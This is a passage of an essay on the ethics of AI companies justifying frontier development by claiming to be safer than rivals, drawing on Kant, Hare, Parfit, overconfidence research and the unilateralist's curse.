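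Shapira may have meant that Anthropic's example causes other people to build. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, makes that claim outright in *Anthropic delenda est*. She writes that the story Dario Amodei told to build his company "gave license to the entire scaling AI industry". She says the other companies have eagerly adopted his "selective counterfactuals", in which a good developer crowds out a bad one and nobody asks what the good one could do to stop the technology altogether. The history supports her only in part, since Altman used the argument in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, and Mistral and DeepSeek entered the field without it. Her other point, that many people find it hard to oppose an industry that seems to have one responsible member, is more plausible, though she doesn't measure the effect.

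Shapira may also have meant that Anthropic's reason would be just as good a reason for any other developer, whether or not anyone copies it. A critic in the online debate about the 15% and 30% risks took this view, finding no principle that would let Anthropic build technology that might end humanity but forbid others to, and concluded that no laboratory should build it. To judge this view, we need to know what principle Anthropic is acting on and whether being safer can be part of it.

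### Reasons that anyone could use

Universalizability requires that a reason that justifies one agent's act also justify the same act by any other agent in relevantly similar circumstances. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version in 1785. His formula of universal law tells people to act only on a maxim they can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is a personal policy with three parts: an act, the circumstances for it and the end it serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* describes the test in four steps. You state your maxim, imagine a world in which everyone acts on it as if by a law of nature, ask whether that world is conceivable, and then ask whether you could rationally will to act on your maxim there. Kant's example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would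 believe such promises and he would get no money.

Readers of Kant disagree about what goes wrong in that world. Some say it is logically impossible, because the man would be making a promise where promises no longer exist. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard (1985) prefers a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if everyone's acting on it would defeat its purpose. The logical reading can't deal with violence, because killing stays possible however many people kill, but hers can. She imagines someone who murders a more successful candidate to get a job. If everyone got jobs this way, the murderer would be the next victim and could never be secure in the post. Korsgaard also explains why helping the poor passes the test. If everyone helped, there might be no poor people left, but that would achieve the helper's purpose.

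A developer might act on the maxim "When I expect less careful people to build dangerous AI, I will build it before they do, to make catastrophe less likely." If every group with this expectation acted on it, each would start a laboratory and give the others one more rival they consider careless. If the developers wanted only to be first, universal adoption would defeat their purpose immediately, because they cannot all be first.

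Developers that accept the argument say they want to make catastrophe less likely. Whether they would achieve this if they all acted on the argument depends on how new laboratories affect the old ones. If careful entrants drove careless companies out of business, universal action would serve its purpose, as it would if everyone helped the poor. If they only added to the number of companies racing, it would make that purpose harder to achieve. So far the second description fits better. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all grew partly out of distrust of an earlier laboratory, and those earlier laboratories are all still building AI.

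Other maxims do better on Korsgaard's test, and participants in the same online debate suggested two. A developer could release only models that match its top competitor's, immediately afterwards and at a slightly lower price, while lobbying for regulation. If every developer did this, nobody would release a more capable model, which would serve the purpose well. Or a developer could announce loudly that it might be building a doomsday machine, ask governments to shut down its whole industry, and try to improve the industry only while they refused. If every developer did this, governments would hear the same request from all of them. Those who suggested these maxims did not think any existing laboratory was following them.

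Anthropic's defenders have a reason to distrust Kant's test here. Korsgaard concedes that his theory is least plausible when other people have already introduced evil into a situation. Kant notoriously denied that a person may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. A developer that sees a reckless company about to build AGI will feel that it is in a similar position and should not be bound by rules made for a better world. But Korsgaard adds that the theory works best against the temptation to make an exception of oneself, and a developer that condemns others for building what it builds may be giving in to that temptation. Kant's example also differs from the AI race because everyone in it knows who the murderer is, while each AI company thinks it is the one protecting the victim.

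### Whether being safer is a relevant difference

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare argued in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that universalizability belongs to the logic of moral language. A person who calls an act right must say the same of any act like it in the relevant respects, or give up the claim to be making a moral judgement. LeMasters retells Hare's main example in *Hare on Universalizability*. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors have their debtors imprisoned. B is inclined to say that he ought to put A in prison. But then he must agree that C ought to put him in prison, which he cannot sincerely want. This holds even if C does not intend to imprison B, or does not exist, because B only has to imagine the same case with the roles reversed.

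The AI companies form a similar chain. OpenAI's founders distrusted the people in charge of Google's AI, and Amodei later gave a similar reason for leaving OpenAI. A founder who thinks distrust of the leading laboratory justifies building a rival has to accept that the same reasoning justifies others in building a rival to his own laboratory when it leads and they distrust him.

B can escape by finding a relevant difference between the two debts, and a developer can do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that a principle can be universal without being general. It must not refer to any individual, but it may be as specific as its author likes. "Anthropic may build" is therefore not a universal principle, but "a company that lets outsiders inspect its training and stops when they find a serious danger may build" is one, even if few or no companies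 qualify.

This leaves room for cheating, because a founder could describe his own company in such detail that no other company fits. Hare guards against this by letting you count a property as relevant only if you would still count it when other people have it and you are the one affected. Being safer passes this test for a developer that would give way to a safer one, but not for a developer that thinks safety is a reason to build only when the safer company is its own.

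The philosopher Don Locke thought Hare's thesis was trivial, since it amounts to saying that cases are alike unless they are different. Logic alone can't settle whether a safety record matters more than a country of origin, for example, but it does require a developer to name the difference it relies on, so that others can check whether that difference exists. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that some moral judgements aren't universal at all. A pacifist may say "I ought not to fight" without condemning those who do. A researcher could speak this way about joining a laboratory, leaving colleagues free to refuse, but a developer that justifies itself by its rivals' faults can't, because it has already judged those rivals.

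Locke also argued, as LeMasters reports, that a person could consistently hold that they ought to do one thing, but that anyone in their situation who sincerely believes they ought to do something else ought to do that instead. This helps the developers, because it means Hare's logic does not rule out telling people to act on their sincere beliefs. If "build if you believe you are safer" is a bad rule, it must be because of what happens when people follow it.

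Marcus Singer argued in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961) that if the results of everyone's doing something would be disastrous, then not everyone ought to do it, and that if not everyone ought to do it, nobody ought to do it without adequate justification. *The Generalization Argument Defended* treats the two steps as a hypothetical syllogism. Hare rejected this style of argument. According to Loginov's *The Discussion on the Principle of Universalizability in Moral Philosophy* (2018), he called generalization useless and misleading in ethics. But Singer's approach, unlike Hare's, brings out that many acts together can do more harm than the sum of the same acts taken singly. A million lies told close together may do much more than a million times the damage to trust that one lie does. Similarly, one extra laboratory may hardly change the pace of AI, while ten could convince investors and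 governments that they are in a race.

Singer's argument does not show that nobody may build powerful AI, though. He accepted that it fails when the results would also be disastrous if nobody acted that way. If everyone grew food and did nothing else, people would die of cold, but if nobody grew food they would starve, so it can't be wrong to farm. Amodei thinks humanity would lose enormous benefits if nobody built powerful AI. If he is right and that loss would be a disaster, then it is permissible for some people to build it, but they need an adequate justification for being the ones who do. Wages and prices can determine who farms. The cost of computing power also limits the number of AI developers, but it selects those who can raise money, whether or not they are careful.

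### Three rules that a developer might follow

A company that says it is safer than its rivals could have any of three rules in mind:

- Build if you are in fact safer.
- Build if you believe you are safer.
- Let it be a public rule that whoever believes this may build.

The rule "build if you are in fact safer" depends on whom a developer must be safer than. If being safer than one rival is enough, the rule permits every developer except the least safe. If a developer must be safer than all its rivals, the rule permits at most one developer at a time. On this stricter reading, Shapira is wrong, because Anthropic could be entitled to build without making it okay for anybody else. The same would be true of any other company that turned out to be the safest.

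But nobody can follow this rule directly, because a developer has only its evidence and its beliefs about its own safety. The founders of OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 had to compare existing companies with laboratories that had not yet trained a model. For a founder making that decision, "build if you are in fact safer" and "build if you believe you are safer" give the same instruction. The two rules differ when someone else can check the claim, either by demanding proof before the developer builds or by judging its record afterwards. Even the first rule doesn't guarantee a good result, since the safest developer can still raise the total risk if its systems add to its rivals' systems instead of replacing them.

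"Build if you believe you are safer" is much easier to apply, and it licenses every sincere entrant. OpenAI qualified in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023, if their founders meant what they said. Google also qualifies if its leaders think they are more careful than the newcomers, so by accepting this rule OpenAI's founders would have licensed the company they were trying to stop. A government that distrusts foreign companies could use the rule too. These beliefs can't all be true if they concern the same kind of safety, and founders have obvious reasons to overrate themselves.

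Still, a rule about beliefs has some merit. People have to act on limited information, and we don't usually blame a doctor when the treatment that the evidence favoured turns out badly. The natural fix is to require that the belief be reasonable. In American law, someone who mistakes a harmless stranger for an attacker can generally claim self-defence only if a reasonable person could have made the same mistake. Under this rule, a developer would have to show what evidence it had, that it had looked for evidence against its belief, and that someone without a stake in the company could have reached the same conclusion.

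A public rule that any developer may build if it believes it is safer than its rivals has further effects, because everyone can plan around it. Investors know that a founder who makes the claim has permission to build. Insincere founders make it too, since nobody can check what they believe, and a legislature that has accepted the rule has no ground for stopping any of them. If a road authority let drivers set their own speed limits according to how skilled they thought they were, some could safely drive faster, but those who overestimated their skill would also speed up, and even the skilled drivers would be less safe.

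Kant's test comes closest to this public version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of it assumes that people in the imagined world know that everyone breaks promises when it suits them, so no practice of promising could arise. A developer can answer that it only made a decision about itself and never proposed a public rule. That answer is weaker because the companies published their reasons in launch announcements and essays, where the next founder can use them.

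### How a rule can defeat its own aim

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person will be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. The simplest cases are those where the theory gives people different aims, each person's success depends partly on what others do, and nobody's choice affects anyone else's choice. Self-interest is often self-defeating in this way. Parfit's examples include fishermen who each try to catch more from an overfished sea, and the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

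In the arms race, two countries can each secretly develop a new weapon. Each would most like to be the only one that has it. Its second choice is that neither has it, its third is that both do, and its last is that only the other does. Each does better by developing the weapon whatever the other does, so both develop it and end up worse off than if neither had. Two AI companies would be in the same position if each cared most about beating the other. Both would build frontier AI, and the result would be worse by both companies' standards than if neither had.

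The companies say they want to prevent a catastrophe, an aim they all share. Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, holds that theories which give everyone the same aims avoid direct self-defeat by definition. But such a theory can still fail when people follow it badly. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, explains that self-defeat is indirect when it results from trying to follow a theory, or from being disposed to follow it, rather than from doing what the theory recommends. That description fits the rule "build if you believe you are safer" well. If most developers overrate themselves, each can try to lower the risk while together they raise it, even if none of them is selfish or dishonest.

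Developers can also reach a bad outcome when their beliefs are accurate. Suppose two developers care only about preventing a catastrophe and agree about every probability. The risk is zero if neither builds and 30% if only one does. If both build, it is 20%, because each catches some of the other's mistakes. If each expects the other to build, each can truthfully say that building too lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. Both then build, and the world runs a 20% risk when it could have had none. This case does not meet Parfit's definition, because if each expected the other to abstain, each would be right to abstain too. The rule "do what is safest, given what the other will do" permits both outcomes.

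Parfit thought that no plausible moral theory could be directly collectively self-defeating. In *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* (2024), Budolfson argues that morality itself sometimes is. If he is right, a critic can't refute the developers' rule just by showing that it turns out badly when everyone follows it. The bad outcome would still be a strong reason for a government not to adopt the rule.

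Parfit also doubted that the arms race was a true dilemma of this kind. Countries may hide their research, but each can usually see what the other produces and deploys, and they face the same choice repeatedly. One country's restraint may therefore lead the other to hold back. AI companies can also see what their rivals release, though not always what they are training, so a developer that assumes its restraint would change nothing probably underestimates the effect.

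For true dilemmas, Parfit describes political solutions, which make the harmful choice impossible or penalise it, and moral solutions, which change people. People might become trustworthy enough to promise restraint if others promise it too, or they might become Kantians, who do only what they could rationally will everyone to do. He notes that situations are often easier to change than people, but that most political solutions need many people to cooperate, each of whom may prefer to leave the effort to the others.

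### Whether all the developers can be right

If five developers each claim to be safer than all the others on the same scale, at least four of them are wrong. But the companies mean different things by safety, as their founding complaints showed, so they can all be right, each on its own scale.

Suppose developer A has the best safeguards against misuse, such as criminals using its models to make weapons. Developer B is best at alignment, and developer C has accepted the strictest limits on what its owners can do with their power. The invented figures below show the chance of each type of catastrophe if each developer builds AGI. To keep the sums simple, assume at most one of them can happen.

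| Type of catastrophe | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Misalignment | 9% | 4% | 7% |
| Concentrated power | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Total | 16% | 18% | 17% |

Each developer can truthfully say that it is the safest on the measure it cares about most. Adding up the figures makes A the safest overall, but only if all three catastrophes are equally bad. Someone might count misalignment double because people can overthrow a tyrant but cannot come back from extinction. B then has the lowest score, with 22 against 24 for C and 25 for A. Someone who fears permanent tyranny most might instead double concentrated power, and then C has the lowest score, with 19 against 21 for A and 26 for B.

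Comparing the developers in pairs doesn't help. A is safer than B on two of the three measures, B is safer than C on two, and C is safer than A on two, so each can truthfully claim to be safer than a rival on most measures.

The rule "build if you are in fact safer" gives no definite answer until someone chooses the measures of safety and decides how much each one counts. Facts can't settle all of that, because people may reasonably disagree about whether extinction is twice or ten times as bad as permanent tyranny. A developer that chooses its own weights will be tempted to favour what it does well. But if one developer is worse than another on every measure, no weighting makes it the safer of the two.

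The claims can also all be true if they are made at different times. Suppose four companies enter one after another, with risks of 30%, 25%, 20% and 15% on a scale everyone accepts. Each company after the first can truthfully say at its founding that it is safer than all the existing ones. Once all four are building, only the last can still say so. A rule applied only at founding would license the second, third and fourth companies to build indefinitely, and could license a fifth if its risk were 14%. If the rule applied continuously, it would license only one company at any time.

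A developer's claim to be the safest can also stop being true because the developer changes or a rival improves. The developer may still be right to stay, but it needs a new argument for doing so, because the comparison that justified its entry no longer holds.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. By Hare's standard this was the right kind of promise, because it applied OpenAI's own argument to a company in OpenAI's position. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before he resigned, regards the clause as mostly unrealistic. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he expects that a laboratory with no further reason to race won't simply shut down, and suggests that it could stop trying to make its models more capable and work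 on products and reliability instead.

### Who would issue the licence

We let surgeons cut people open and forbid almost everyone else to do it, and nobody thinks this is inconsistent, because surgeons have a relevant skill and anyone who acquires it can become one. A safer developer can similarly argue that anyone who is careful enough may build frontier AI, and that most of its rivals aren't. This is a good answer to the critic who could find no principle that allowed one company and forbade the rest.

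The argument does not entitle a developer to decide for itself that it satisfies the principle. A surgeon needs a licence as well as skill, and the people who examine her before she operates can revoke the licence and don't share her fees. A talented amateur who could pass the examination still may not open a clinic on his own judgment, even if the local surgeon is worse. Frontier developers in the United States hold no comparable licence to train their models, and in practice they have mostly assessed themselves.

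A developer might reply that it can't wait for a licensing board that doesn't exist. In an emergency, we let a bystander with some medical knowledge do her best, but we expect her to want an ambulance to come and to hand over when it does. We can judge a developer similarly, by whether it helps to create an authority that could refuse it permission. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators permanent access is a step in that direction, though the evaluators could not forbid a training run.

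Anthropic's earlier record is less favourable. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have created a state office called the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic argued successfully for removing the office, saying that its mandate was too vague and that it might harm start-ups and innovation, depending on its political agenda. Saunders objected that the office would only have advised the state's attorney general and could not have imposed fines. He thought it could have recruited people who understood AI and spoken for the public when companies took great risks. Anthropic's worry about a badly designed regulator was reasonable, but Saunders wished Anthropic had proposed a better design, since removing the office left the companies to judge themselves.

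Where no such authority exists, Saunders proposes that people choose rules that would be good for anyone in a similar situation to adopt, including people who are wrong about that situation. This is a form of rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules they fall under and rules by their results. Several of his rules concern racing. By his definition, Alice is racing Bob if she does something that is bad for others because it makes her more likely to win, and justifies it by saying that her victory would be better for the world than his. She is racing even if her effort doesn't make Bob go any faster. Any Western laboratory whose staff think it would be better if everyone slowed down is therefore racing by this definition.

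Saunders wants Alice to do several things before she relies on this justification. She should seek the broadest legitimate authority she can get for her decision, and at least involve people who have no money or power at stake. She should write down the conditions under which she would stop racing. She should find out how close Bob really is, and if he has mostly been copying her, she shouldn't assume he could overtake her. She should compare the harm of Bob's winning with the harm of the race itself, and seriously try to negotiate even if she expects to fail. Saunders believes some laboratories would handle dangerous technology more responsibly than others, but he says the size of the difference is uncertain and could change.

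He also asks for overwhelming evidence of net benefit before anyone imposes a serious risk on other people, with independent reviewers to check for bias. Benefits worth 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, he writes, though ten times might be. A developer that replaced a 30% risk of catastrophe with a 15% one would remove twice as much risk as it imposed, far short of ten times. His margin allows for errors in the developer's estimates, which the rule "build if you believe you are safer" does not.

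Readers objected that a tenfold margin would severely disadvantage honest developers. If conscientious developers were the only ones to follow such a rule, they would leave the frontier to companies that ignored it, and the competitor-baseline argument would apply to the rule itself. One suggestion was to require instead a 95% chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for the developer's own bias. Saunders accepts that caution has drawbacks, but says he fears the harms of action more than those of inaction, and thinks this is the right attitude towards irrecoverable failures.

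## How far a developer's own judgement that it is safer can be trusted

A developer that builds AI because it believes it is safer than its rivals is relying on its opinion of itself, and most people judge themselves favourably. In a study published in 1981, the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson asked 81 people in the United States and 80 in Sweden to compare their driving with that of the other participants. Some rated their safety and the others their skill. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes thought they were safer than the median driver. On skill, 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes put themselves above the median. Only half of a group can be above its median, so many of these drivers ranked lower than they thought.

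Koppel and colleagues repeated the study online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. On the scale closest to Svenson's, 93% rated themselves safer than the median driver and 91% more skilled. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect and have also found it among college teachers judging their teaching and couples judging their marriages. People even tend to think they are less biased than others, so a founder's assurance that he has allowed for his own bias is weak evidence by itself.

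### How most people can rate themselves above average without bias

*Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) argues that perfectly rational people can produce results like Svenson's, which many psychologists took as proof of overconfidence. Benoît and Dubra's earlier working paper, *Overconfidence?* (2007), gives a simple example with 90 drivers, of whom 30 are bad, 30 are middling and 30 are good. Over a year, a bad driver has a four in five chance of causing an accident, a middling driver has a two in five chance, and a good driver never causes one. At first no driver knows which kind they are.

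After a year, about 54 of the 90 will have caused no accident: all 30 good drivers, 18 middling ones and 6 bad ones. Each of the 54 can work out that they have a 30 in 54 chance of being a good driver, so 60% of the drivers rate themselves above average without making a mistake in reasoning. The other 36 conclude that they are probably bad. The average of everyone's beliefs matches the true mixture of a third of each kind.

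This can explain only part of the effect. Benoît and Dubra prove that if people report their median belief, the position they think they are as likely to be above as below, at most 40% of a population can rationally place itself in the top 20%. Svenson's Swedish drivers stay within limits of this kind, but his American drivers don't. On skill, 46% of the Americans placed themselves in the top 20%, which is 26 points above 20% but only 6 points above the limit.

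*Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) tested for real bias by having people bet on their own performance. In one choice, participants could win $10 if they scored in the top 30% on a quiz, or draw a poker chip from a bag for a 50% chance of $10. If more than 60% of them thought they had at least an even chance of reaching the top 30%, they couldn't all be reasoning well, because half of 60% would already fill the top 30%. The paper's two experiments, both with easy quizzes, found real overconfidence, though not on every test. Two other teams also found it, and two did not.

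An AI company whose models have never caused a disaster is like the driver with no accidents. It has some reason to think well of itself, and so do its rivals. If two drivers from the example have each had a clean year and know nothing about each other, each can calculate a 48% chance of being the better driver, a 19% chance of being the worse one and a 33% chance of a tie. Two companies could likewise each rationally believe that it is more likely to be the safer one than the less safe one. But once each driver learns of the other's clean year, neither has reason to think they are better.

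This suggests a way to tell whether an AI company's confidence is rational or biased. A rational company would become less sure that it was the safest when it learned that a rival had equally good safeguards, while a biased one would find reasons why the rival's safeguards didn't count. It would also help if companies gave probabilities. If each of five developers put its chance of being the safest at 60%, the total would be 300%, though only one can be the safest. In a large population, that would be strong evidence of bias, because rational estimates must average out to the true share. But five companies might all have had misleadingly good experiences. A better test would be to compare many specific forecasts by each developer with the results, such as forecasts of how often outside attackers will get past its own safeguards and its rivals'. If a developer kept overrating itself, bad luck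 would become an implausible explanation.

### The unilateralist's curse

Too many developers may enter the field even if none of them is biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who can each take some step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of whether the step would do more good than harm contain random errors. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see this, but only one person has to get it wrong for the step to be taken, so whether it happens depends on whoever is most optimistic. The paper's examples include Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not done so.

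The calculation is short. Let *p* be the chance that any one person wrongly judges a harmful step to be beneficial. The chance that this person gets it right is 1 − *p*. If there are *N* people and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them get it right is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one gets it wrong is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose ten developers are each deciding whether to enter the frontier, every entry would be harmful, and each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking its own would be beneficial. The chance that at least one enters is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and the chance that two or more enter is 26%. With twenty developers, the chance of at least one entry rises to 88%. A harmful entry is therefore likely even though each developer is quite reliable on its own.

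The people who act will also overestimate how much good they are doing. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' cases, the true value of the step is −1, and people's estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile, and with four people the chance that at least one acts is about half. Those who think it worthwhile will estimate its value at about +0.5 on average, which is 1.5 too high, even though the errors across the whole group cancel out.

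Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project, is another of the paper's examples. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He guessed correctly that other scientists could discover the same thing, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the likelihood of a German bomb project outweighed the danger of sharing the idea, and he told colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. If other physicists had kept silent for the same reasons, their restraint had no effect once one of them changed his mind.

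The 65% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent, and they probably aren't. AI founders have often worked together, and they read the same research and hear one another's arguments. If all ten developers thought exactly alike, the chance of any harmful entry would fall to 10%, but all ten would then enter together. If they formed two camps of five that each thought alike, the chance would be 19%. The average number of mistaken entrants is one in all these cases, so correlated errors make harmful entry less likely but increase the number of developers who enter when it happens.

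A shared bias is worse, because it raises each developer's chance of error. If that chance were 30% instead of 10%, and the errors were otherwise independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the ten would enter. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, treats such optimism as a separate problem, since it would mislead even someone acting alone.

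The model also assumes that the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it. A developer that claims to be safer denies this, because it thinks its own entry would help and a careless company's would not. The calculation for the ten developers still holds if every entry would in fact be harmful. But if one developer's entry would actually be an improvement, the group should want only that developer to enter. The curse then gives each developer a reason to doubt its estimate, but doesn't show which of them should stay out.

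### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone, to the point where the group as a whole no longer acts too often. One way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. The table shows the effects different procedures could have on the ten developers, if their errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

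| How the ten developers decide | Chance of a harmful entry |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 65% |
| One of them, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all | 10% |
| They enter only if at least six are in favour | about 0.015% |
| They average their estimates and act on the result | about 0.0025% |

The last two figures look too good because they depend heavily on the assumption that developers make mistakes independently. If all ten developers made the same mistakes at the same time, every procedure in the table would fail 10% of the time. A vote among companies with the same friends and investors is therefore less reassuring than one that includes people who came to the question from different backgrounds.

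Sharing evidence may be impossible, because companies keep secrets and some information is dangerous to spread. A developer can still correct its own estimate by asking what it would believe if it were the only one that thought entry was a good idea. Bidders at auctions have to make the same correction, because the winner has probably overestimated what the item is worth. In Bostrom and colleagues' worked example, an action is as likely to be good as bad, and both its true value and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. They concede that few real decisions come with such precise numbers.

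People can also defer to the group in how they act without changing what they believe. They can follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote and accept the result. If they can't hold a vote, they can consider how one would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks. The following year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

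Deciding who should vote is hard. On the narrowest version, only the leaders of a few AI companies would vote on whether AI companies should exist. This would exclude people who could have founded a laboratory but thought it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues note that leaving them out would skew the vote towards action. They also raise the possibility that everyone affected by the decision should have a say.

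The curse also applies when any one developer can block a joint action. If a slowdown needs all ten developers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it would do harm, the slowdown fails 65% of the time. A company that refuses to join because it trusts its own judgement should therefore discount that judgement as much as a company that enters for the same reason.

Critics say this advice would have stopped many good things. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what we now regard as progress came from mavericks their contemporaries disapproved of. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, adds Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, among others, and argues that ordinary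 conformity already holds people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that even if unilateral action has done good overall, people may still do too much of it in some areas. A mistaken AI developer would also impose the risk on everyone, whereas Schindler and Tubman took most of it themselves.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks the curse matters most where disasters are rare but enormous, regulation is weak and the technology is new, and he names future AI as a case of all three. In some other fields, institutions already keep the curse in check. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on to the next stage of development even if it might have side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people think worthless,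 since society gains from the few that work. If Armstrong is right, the example of entrepreneurs is weak support for starting a frontier AI laboratory.

### Who starts an AI company

Benoît and Dubra note that most people rank themselves below average on difficult tasks. Making superhuman AI safe is surely a difficult task, so the typical person would probably not claim to be better at it than Google. But the people who found AI companies come disproportionately from those most confident that they would do it well.

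Suppose 1,000 people could start a laboratory, and 100 of them would run a safer one than the existing leader. Each person judges correctly 90% of the time whether theirs would be safer, and everyone who expects to be safer goes ahead. Then 90 of the 100 who would be safer go ahead, and so do 90 of the other 900, who wrongly expect to be safer. Half of the 180 founders are therefore wrong about being safer, even though everyone's judgement was 90% accurate. A founder who remembers being right nine times out of ten may not realise that his chance of being right about this is only one in two.

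The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found experimental evidence of this kind of selection in a game where people chose whether to enter a market. According to Benoît and colleagues, far too many entered when the players had volunteered knowing that their winnings would depend on skill. Founding a company selects people more strongly than signing up for an experiment, and the selection continues afterwards. Investors back founders who convince them, researchers join the laboratory they already think is safest, and those who lose faith often leave. The remaining staff's agreement that their company is the responsible one is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

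Money adds to the problem. In the unilateralist's curse, everyone is trying to do what is best for the world, but the founders of a leading laboratory can become billionaires if they decide that the world needs it. In the example above, suppose the prospect of personal gain leads half of the 900 people who wouldn't be safer to believe that they would be. Then 450 of them go ahead along with the 90 who are right, and only one founder in six is safer. Unlike random errors, this bias doesn't cancel out when several companies compare their judgements, because they all have a reason to err in the same direction.

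Status and loyalty have similar effects. A chief executive who advises presidents would lose much of his importance by deciding that a rival should take the lead. An employee may find it painful to conclude that friends she admires are making the world more dangerous, even if she has already made enough money to retire. So giving up pay may show that someone is sincere, but they can still be badly wrong about themselves.

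These pressures are stronger on a company that already exists than on a group of friends deciding whether to start one. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI later ruled out a listing that year, citing safety concerns. A company preparing to sell shares has investors, employees and customers who would suffer if it decided that it wasn't safer than its rivals.

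### When equally informed rivals each rank themselves first

Philosophers who study disagreement ask what you should believe when someone as well informed and capable as you reaches a different conclusion. David Christensen's example is a restaurant bill. You and a friend, who is as good at arithmetic as you are, work out each diner's share in your heads. You get $43 and she gets $45. Until you check, the two answers seem about equally likely to be right, so you shouldn't assume that she made a mistake just because her answer differs from yours.

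According to the equal weight view, which Adam Elga defends, you may trust yourself more than a rival only if you have a reason that doesn't come from the disputed question itself. If five equally informed developers each ranked itself the safest, each would need such a reason to trust its own judgement more. Without one, each should put its chance of being right at about 20%. A developer couldn't dismiss the other four as biased in their own favour, because it is in the same position. A better record of predicting how its models would behave could give it an independent reason.

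Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the disagreement is about. On his account, a developer that has assessed that evidence correctly when the others haven't may be justified in staying more confident than the equal weight view allows. This seems right, but developers that have misread the evidence will also think they have read it correctly, so Kelly's account does little to help a developer find out whether its own reading is correct.

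Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational people begin with the same assumptions, and each knows the other's estimate of a probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must be equal. Bostrom and colleagues point out that real people rarely begin with the same assumptions. But when rival developers have heard each other's claims and each still ranks itself safest, a lack of communication alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Either they started from different assumptions, or they don't trust each other to be honest and rational, or at least one of them is reasoning badly.

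AI companies are also not equally informed, because each knows much more about itself than about its rivals. When asked at *The New York Times*' DealBook Summit in November 2026 whether Anthropic's approach was safe, Sam Altman said, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." TheWrap reports that he blamed race dynamics "in the fog of war" and called for shared safety standards and more openness between competitors.

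Altman's candid answer is awkward for anyone who justifies building AI by comparison with a rival. A company can know its own safeguards well and still not know whether it is safer than a competitor it can't inspect. His suggestion of more openness is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend as a first defence against the curse. It would suit OpenAI to raise doubts about a rival whose shares were due to begin trading the next day, but that doesn't make his answer untrue, and he said Anthropic knew just as little about OpenAI.

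### What insiders know

Developers can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that people inside a laboratory know things no outsider does, such as which warnings its leaders ignored and whether they have ever delayed a model when doing so hurt the company. Many founders have also worked at a rival. The people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence knew it firsthand, so their opinion of it deserves more weight than a newspaper reader's.

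But what they learned there was mostly about the company they left. When they decided to start a new one, they had to compare a laboratory they had seen under pressure with one that hadn't yet faced any. Their knowledge also goes out of date. By late 2026 Anthropic's founders had been away from OpenAI for more than five years, and both companies had since grown enormously and replaced most of their models and many of their staff. People who leave a company in anger may also judge it more harshly than equally well-informed colleagues who stay.

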